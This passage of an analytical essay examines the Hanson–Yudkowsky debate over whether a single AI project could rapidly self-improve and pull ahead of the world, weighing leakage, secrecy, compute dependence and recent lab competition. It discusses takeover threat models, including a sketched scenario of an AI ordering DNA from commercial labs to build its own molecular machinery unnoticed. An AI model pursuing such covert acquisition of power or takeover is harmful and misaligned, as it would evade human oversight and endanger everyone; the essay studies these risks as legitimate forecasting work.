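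Yudkowsky answers the point about diminishing returns by citing human evolution. If intelligence got exponentially harder to improve, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken far longer than the step from ape-like ancestors to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't take ten times as long. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns in evolution, but it doesn't measure *k* for software. Yudkowsky says nobody understands thinking well enough to do Fermi's calculation for it.

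Even if *k* exceeds one, growth may be slow. In Fermi's reactor, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them, so it grew at their pace. If *k* had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that could improve itself just by rewriting its code might behave like the faster reactor. An AI that had to wait for a new chip factory at each step would give its rivals years to respond.

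For a local takeoff, it matters more whether the loop runs inside one project or across the whole economy. In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky considers a team that creates only 1% of the progress it uses. If the team makes its own work 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by just 0.5%, because the other 99% comes from outside. This is very close to Hanson's argument. The world economy could be well above the threshold while every firm in it was far below, and one project could take off alone only if it did most of the relevant work itself.

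Yudkowsky expected advanced technology to make this kind of self-sufficiency possible. A factory that could build anything from atoms, including copies of itself, could do the work of its own suppliers. Hanson had already listed such factories among what he called "dreams of autarky", so the two had a real disagreement, though neither had much evidence because no such factories existed.

### Secrets and trade

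Yudkowsky also doubted that AI projects would leak as much as Hanson expected. He said the projects shared little with each other, and differences in design would make it hard for one AI to use what another had learned. At Jane Street he cited the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, as proof that an organisation can keep technical secrets. Hanson cited Silicon Valley, where such secrets leak constantly.

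Both examples are real, and they mostly show that leakage depends on who runs the project. Carl Shulman had made a similar point in 2008, noting that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its secrets from the Nazis better than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Hanson replied that he had said only that human projects leak far more than humans leaked to chimpanzees, and had never denied that people keep secrets.

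How long a leader has to keep a secret depends on how fast it is moving. "Total Nano Domination" describes a race to build brain emulations in which the winner is one day ahead and its ems already run at 10,000 times human speed. An hour gives them more than a year of thinking time. If they use it to reach 100,000 times human speed, the next hour gives them eleven years. Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in this scenario and was using it to show how unstable such races could become. Hanson asked whether the scenario assumed that the winners could build everything they needed on the spot without losing much efficiency. Yudkowsky answered that they would need only a modest amount of very advanced computing hardware that was already available.

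In a comment on "Total Tech Wars", Yudkowsky distinguished worlds in which sharing discoveries keeps everybody close together from worlds in which it doesn't. He put nanotechnology in the first group, where a leader who hoards discoveries will pull ahead but one who trades them won't. With AI he expected "upward cliffs", where a single discovery could give one participant the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared everything until the day before. Hanson said that a claim so far outside past experience needed a very good argument, and that he was still waiting for it.

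Yudkowsky's fullest treatment of the problem is a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on local and distributed explosions. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, he asks, why doesn't the most advanced country get further and further ahead? He answers that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Early humans did get further and further ahead, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to chimpanzees. Hanson largely agrees. Both think that whether one AI project can pull far ahead depends on how much its advances leak to others, but they disagree about whether AI projects will be more like countries or species in this respect.

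They also argued about whether a leader would sell its ems or keep them. Yudkowsky thought that the group with the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research done, and that this advantage would compound. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. If an em can earn $50 an hour working for someone else, using it in-house costs the owner $50 an hour in lost income, however little it costs to run. Shulman objected that selling ems would give away the design, which nobody could protect, so the leader had good reason to keep them and improve them further. His objection seems right for a large lead that is likely to grow, but it is less convincing for a small one, because the leader would be giving up certain income from sales for uncertain benefits from waiting.

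At Jane Street, Yudkowsky and Hanson considered a smaller advantage, ems that run 10% faster than anyone else's. Yudkowsky conceded that in practice an edge of this size wouldn't give its owner control of the world, because markets are inefficient. He had written in 2008 that companies and universities routinely hinder their own scientists enough to waste more than 10% of the scientists' potential. His case therefore depends on one large jump, or a rapid series of them, rather than on a slightly better product whose advantage compounds over time.

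### Architecture and content

A large jump would most likely come from architecture, a mind's general design, rather than from accumulated content. Hanson takes Yudkowsky to expect a foom because an AI can change its architecture and humans can't change theirs. In "Stuck In Throat" he accepts that architecture affects how fast a mind grows. He doubts that people will soon find an architecture that makes so much difference.

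Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why Lenat's program Eurisko had failed. Lenat concluded that it had known too little, and went on to build Cyc, an enormous hand-made collection of common-sense facts. Hanson found Lenat's conclusion plausible. Yudkowsky thought that Lenat was wasting his life and that Eurisko had lacked insight, the kind of abstract understanding that solves a whole range of problems at once. Hanson didn't deny that such insights exist, but he expected a few to have a very wide scope and the great majority to have a narrow one.

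In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson (2010) also argues for content by comparing minds to cities. He cites an estimate that land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, excluding buildings. He put the area's real estate at over 30% of the total for all developed countries, though his own figures come to about 27%. Most of this value comes from how the city is organised, which nobody understands at a deep level. Hanson imagines geniuses who discover the mathematical theory of cities, design a perfect one, earn trillions from it and spend the money on a war machine. Nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting a great many details right, and Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

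The comparison shows well how odd a sudden redesign would be, but cities are much harder to experiment with than software. An AI developer can test many designs on a small scale and copy the best one at almost no cost, which nobody can do with cities. Rivals can copy it too if they get hold of it, so cheap copying makes large jumps more likely but doesn't make them more concentrated in one project.

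Yudkowsky's best evidence for architecture is again the human brain, which differs from a chimpanzee's by only a few million years of evolution. But humans also became able to pass on what they learned, so much of their advantage may be accumulated content. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* has a section on how much architecture and content each contributed.

By 2011 Hanson saw the main issue as how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He granted in *Debating Yudkowsky* that a big enough insight might let one team's AI find the next one faster than all the other researchers combined, but he thought insights that big were unlikely.

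Brain emulation, the technology Hanson favours, could also produce a jump. It needs good scanners, good models of brain cells and cheap computers. If cheap computers arrive last, emulations, or ems, start out expensive and replace human workers gradually as costs fall. The sudden wealth he concedes in "Total Tech Wars" requires one group to complete the models last, when computers are already cheap. If running an em then cost a hundredth of a human wage, a group with the payroll of a thousand people could employ a hundred thousand ems as soon as the first one worked.

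Yudkowsky thought hand-written AI would be in this position, with plenty of computing power available before anybody knew how to use it. In "Billion Dollar Bots", James Miller, another guest contributor, gave a reason to expect a smaller jump with ems. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, and this would be enough to prove that an em worked, years before ems were cheap. Miller expected somebody to do it for the prestige, which would give everyone else warning. This only helps if the modelling is ready early, which Hanson was unsure about.

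### Taking power without outproducing the world

Yudkowsky objected early on to Hanson's measuring capability by something like economic product. In "The First World Takeover" he points out that a single mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the first self-copying molecules together, and that a person with a gun can beat a lion without outweighing it. In both cases the advantage came from the ability to find good designs.

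His view has some historical support, since the East India Company conquered much of India with an income that was a small fraction of world output. So a project wouldn't have to match the world economy, and it could need far less time than the years to parity calculated for firms. It would have to get something others couldn't copy or counter in time. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* includes a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to start building its own molecular machinery. The AI still depends on suppliers, but only for a few days, and they don't know what they are supplying.

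Yudkowsky admits in "Total Nano Domination" that self-copying machines wouldn't be enough to take over the world. Their owner would also need weapons or surveillance, which take a lot of design work, and a week's lead might not be long enough to do it. If that work takes months, economic output matters again, because governments with far larger resources would have time to notice. Hanson worried that if an AI could not take over easily, a project that announced a plan to do so could provoke a serious conflict with people whose strength it had underestimated.

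## AI companies and the argument since 2014

Hanson took up the question again in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Hanson kept most of his 2008 case, but from 2019 he added an argument about how large an organisation can usefully get. Companies that build general-purpose AI now exist, with suppliers, rivals and leaks, so some of the old predictions can be checked.

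### What Hanson kept and what he added

In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson complained that Bostrom assumed a local takeoff without arguing for one. He asked how one small project could improve faster than all the others combined when everyone who writes software is already trying to write it better. He added that keeping its work secret would cost the project the revenue it needs to grow. He compared Bostrom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

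Hanson made the new argument in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that advanced AI would arrive as many separate services, often from different companies. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers, expected a single unified agent to beat such a collection, partly because many hard tasks don't divide neatly into parts. Hanson likened their view to Marx and Engels's expectation that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. He argued that firms do for themselves whatever needs tight coordination or is hard to put in a contract, and that beyond that, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

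Shah and Ngo have been closer to the truth than Drexler about the software. One general model can now translate, recognise images and test programs, tasks that Drexler listed as separate services. But several companies sell such models, so combining these services in one product hasn't left the market with a single producer.

In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson included coordination among the conditions for a foom. The AI would have to manage "its now-enormous internal coordination problems", keep its key innovation from rivals throughout the explosion, and be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool. Evidence on firms only modestly supports the coordination condition, since measured returns to scale are roughly constant. Hanson still expected a global takeoff sometime in the next few centuries.

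In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson added that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve many abilities at once, and powerful secrets that stay inside one project for long are each quite rare. A commenter replied that the first two probably go together. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%, but it rises to 1% if the first two always coincide.

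In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Liron Shapira renewed Yudkowsky's objection to arguing from past trends. Shapira pointed out that no one can learn from the history of economic growth whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would cause human extinction. Shapira thinks a superintelligent AI could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, and that coordinating itself would be easy by comparison.

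Hanson answered in the comments that an AI has such powers only after it has far surpassed all other AIs, so those powers can't explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. He seems right about the order of events. Another commenter doubted that the owners would notice, because companies had no good way to measure dangerous abilities during training. If a careful company did notice and stop, an impatient employee might take the design to a less careful one. Such leaks would keep the race between companies close and make it harder to halt.

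Some of Hanson's other reassurances have held up poorly. In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In 2023 he was reassured that ChatGPT bore little resemblance to a self-improving agent, but companies now run AI models as agents that write software for hours at a time. His argument about leads doesn't depend on either claim, but having misjudged the speed of the technology this much, he may have misjudged other things about it.

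Yudkowsky still expects rapid progress past human level. *The Problem*, which he wrote with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and others (2025), argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence. One of its examples is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This is good evidence that progress needn't pause at human level, but there is little in it to suggest that the leading project would stay ahead, because DeepMind published its method in 2017 and Facebook released a program based on it in 2018 that also beat professionals.

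Reviewers differ over how much of the old foom argument survives in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier finds it in roughly the first two thirds of the book. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *IABIED* (2025), says the pair used to base their argument on a sudden foom. Either way, if any company's superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, that company's lead over its rivals matters much less.

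### How long leads have lasted

Bostrom expected the gaps between AI projects to resemble those between countries' first nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years or decades. The gaps between leading AI companies have been far shorter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 169, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

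The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's five-point lead equaled about four months of normal progress. OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days, so it must already have been far along with its own model. The tie is evidence that similar projects were running in parallel, but it provides little evidence about leakage.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average. In late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and still some months behind. These gaps fit Hanson's guess in "Emulations Go Foom" that the first group would be hardly more than a year ahead.

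Public scores cover only released models, and the leading labs have stronger ones in-house. A lab about to pull far ahead of its rivals would have good reason to keep its best model private. But the November tie would be badly misleading only if one company were holding back much more than the other.

### AI that does AI research

AI now writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research, so a version of Yudkowsky's feedback loop exists. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March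 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

People still do part of the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. It forecasts much faster progress on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, with time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but much AI research is harder to check.

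The loop's ability to sustain itself depends largely on whether doubling the research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* discusses this question. If it does, twice as many AI researchers find improvements that make it possible to run twice as many again, and this continues until something else runs short. If doubling the effort makes algorithms only 1.5 times as good, that gain leads to a further gain of 1.27 times, then 1.15, and the algorithms level off at about 2.7 times their starting quality. The threshold works like Yudkowsky's *k*, and both apply to a whole industry as easily as to one lab.

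Fast progress across the field doesn't show that one lab is pulling away. Suppose two labs' time horizons both double every 3.6 months and one lab is two months ahead. Its models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival's, and that ratio stays constant. If the leader's doubling time fell to three months while the rival's stayed at 3.6, the ratio would grow fourfold over three years, since the leader would complete twelve doublings and the rival ten. METR's trend follows the best public models regardless of who makes them, so it would look much the same in both cases for some time.

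Better evidence of a local takeoff would be a lead, measured in months, that kept growing over several generations of models, including unreleased ones. It would also help to know how much each lab's own AI speeds up its research compared with the models its rivals can use. If a lab stopped selling its best models, gave up the revenue and still kept pulling ahead, that would be very hard to reconcile with Hanson's argument.

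### Papers, people and outputs

AI companies have leaked a great deal of knowledge to competitors. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT series on it. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which tied with OpenAI in November. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own, R1, and described how it had trained it.

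The companies also disclose less than they used to. OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, and gave competition as one reason. Rivals can therefore learn less from publications than before, at least from those of the leading American labs.

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is harder to stop. In 2023 Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to teach a small Meta model to follow instructions, for less than $600. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation copies some of a model's behaviour but not its weights or the method used to build it, and it can't start until the model is on sale. A leader can prevent it by keeping its model off the market, as Shulman thought the owner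 of the first good ems would do.

### Chips, data centres and investors

No leading AI company is nearly as self-sufficient as UberTool. Most of the industry's AI chips are Nvidia designs that TSMC makes in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Google designs its own chips, but it also rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

AI labs could grow quickly at first because other people had already built the factories, data centres and power stations they needed. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman describes a similar head start for the web, which spread fast in the 1990s because homes and offices already had computers and modems. Once a lab has used up the spare capacity, it has to wait for more to be built.

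Scarce computing power could either narrow or widen a leading AI lab's advantage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI systems will need so much computing power that it could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. Chipmakers would then collect much of the labs' gains, as Hanson's list of conditions implies. But higher prices would also drive out poorer competitors, so a leader that had signed long contracts early could end up with fewer rivals.

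The labs also depend on outside funding. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. Its annualised revenue at the time was a little over $20 billion. OpenAI later gave investors a lower target. On DSHR's Blog (2026), the engineer David Rosenthal argues that AI companies can no longer afford the subsidies that have been inflating demand, and that business customers have become less enthusiastic as the subsidies shrink. He expects the bubble to deflate soon. He may be wrong, but a company that has to keep persuading investors can't easily work in secret for years.

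### Revenue and the catch-up formula

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it is higher than a fast-growing company's sales over the past year. The forecasting group Sage put the combined figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.5 billion in December 2025. A year later the total is probably much higher.

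Treat the three as one firm, which is generous to the idea of a runaway leader. They start at $30.5 billion out of a world output of $111 trillion, or one part in about 3,640. Let their revenue triple every year, as OpenAI's did. For the world economy, take 4.5% growth, the middle of the range that Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider reasonable for the next 10 to 15 years. The catch-up formula then gives

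ln(3,640) / (ln 3 − ln 1.045) ≈ 7.8 years.

If the three companies' AI sales tripled every year for seven years, they would reach $67 trillion a year, about 60% of everything the world produces today. This calculation is not a forecast. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that extrapolating from Tesla's fastest years in the same way would imply that Tesla will take over the world economy.

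The calculation also uses revenue in place of value added. If only a quarter of the revenue is value added, the answer rises by a little over a year. If a lab buys more from other firms than it sells, its value added is negative on the simplest definition, and the formula gives no answer.

A global takeoff would make it harder for one firm to catch up. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely within 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly. But some people at AI companies talk about the economy doubling in a year. If it doubled every year, the same three companies would need about 20 years to match the rest of the economy, because it would also be growing much faster.

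### Will AI make firms larger?

AI might weaken whatever limits the size of firms. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a collection of economists' work, includes a chapter on Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Hayek argued that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they need is scattered among people on the spot, who often can't put it into words.

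The same problem affects a large firm. A shop manager who knows the local customers needs some control over the shop, or that knowledge is wasted. According to the chapter, AI changes this by turning unspoken local knowledge into records that headquarters can own, and by letting headquarters process far more information. For example, if a manager's knowledge is worth $50,000 a year to a shop and central control would save $30,000 through better coordination with other shops, the chain does better to leave the manager in charge. If AI lets headquarters capture 60% of that knowledge, central control loses only $20,000 worth and becomes the better choice. The chapter therefore predicts larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, especially where a firm's assets are worth more when it runs them together.

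The mechanism is plausible, but AI could also limit firm growth. Turning knowledge into data should increase leakage, because rivals can copy or steal a written record much more easily than a manager's intuition. Managers who expect headquarters to replace them also have less reason to share what they know. And AI could find suppliers and draft contracts, which would make it cheaper to buy from other firms. Coase saw that the telephone could likewise have either effect, and nobody knows yet which effect of AI will be larger.

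AI developers' costs are a separate reason to expect concentration among them. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among developers but find large economies of scale and scope. Training a model is a large one-time cost, which the developer can then spread over every customer and many kinds of task. Korinek and Vipra worry that one supplier may come to dominate the market, or that companies will merge with their suppliers and business customers. Such mergers would also make AI companies less dependent on outsiders, and Hanson's argument relies on that dependence.

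Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). An automated firm could copy its best worker, with everything that worker knows, as many times as it could afford. That would remove the limits on growth that Penrose and Williamson described. Patel asks why such a firm would buy from another firm when it could make its own copy of any specialist it needed.

He expects much larger firms but not necessarily a single one. Borrowing an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, he says that profits and losses provide an outside check that a firm's internal planning needs. A firm that grows too large may pursue internal targets that no longer match what customers want. This check may be slow, since a firm with a big enough lead could serve its customers badly for years before it lost them. Copying favours a single firm only if one developer keeps a much better model to itself.
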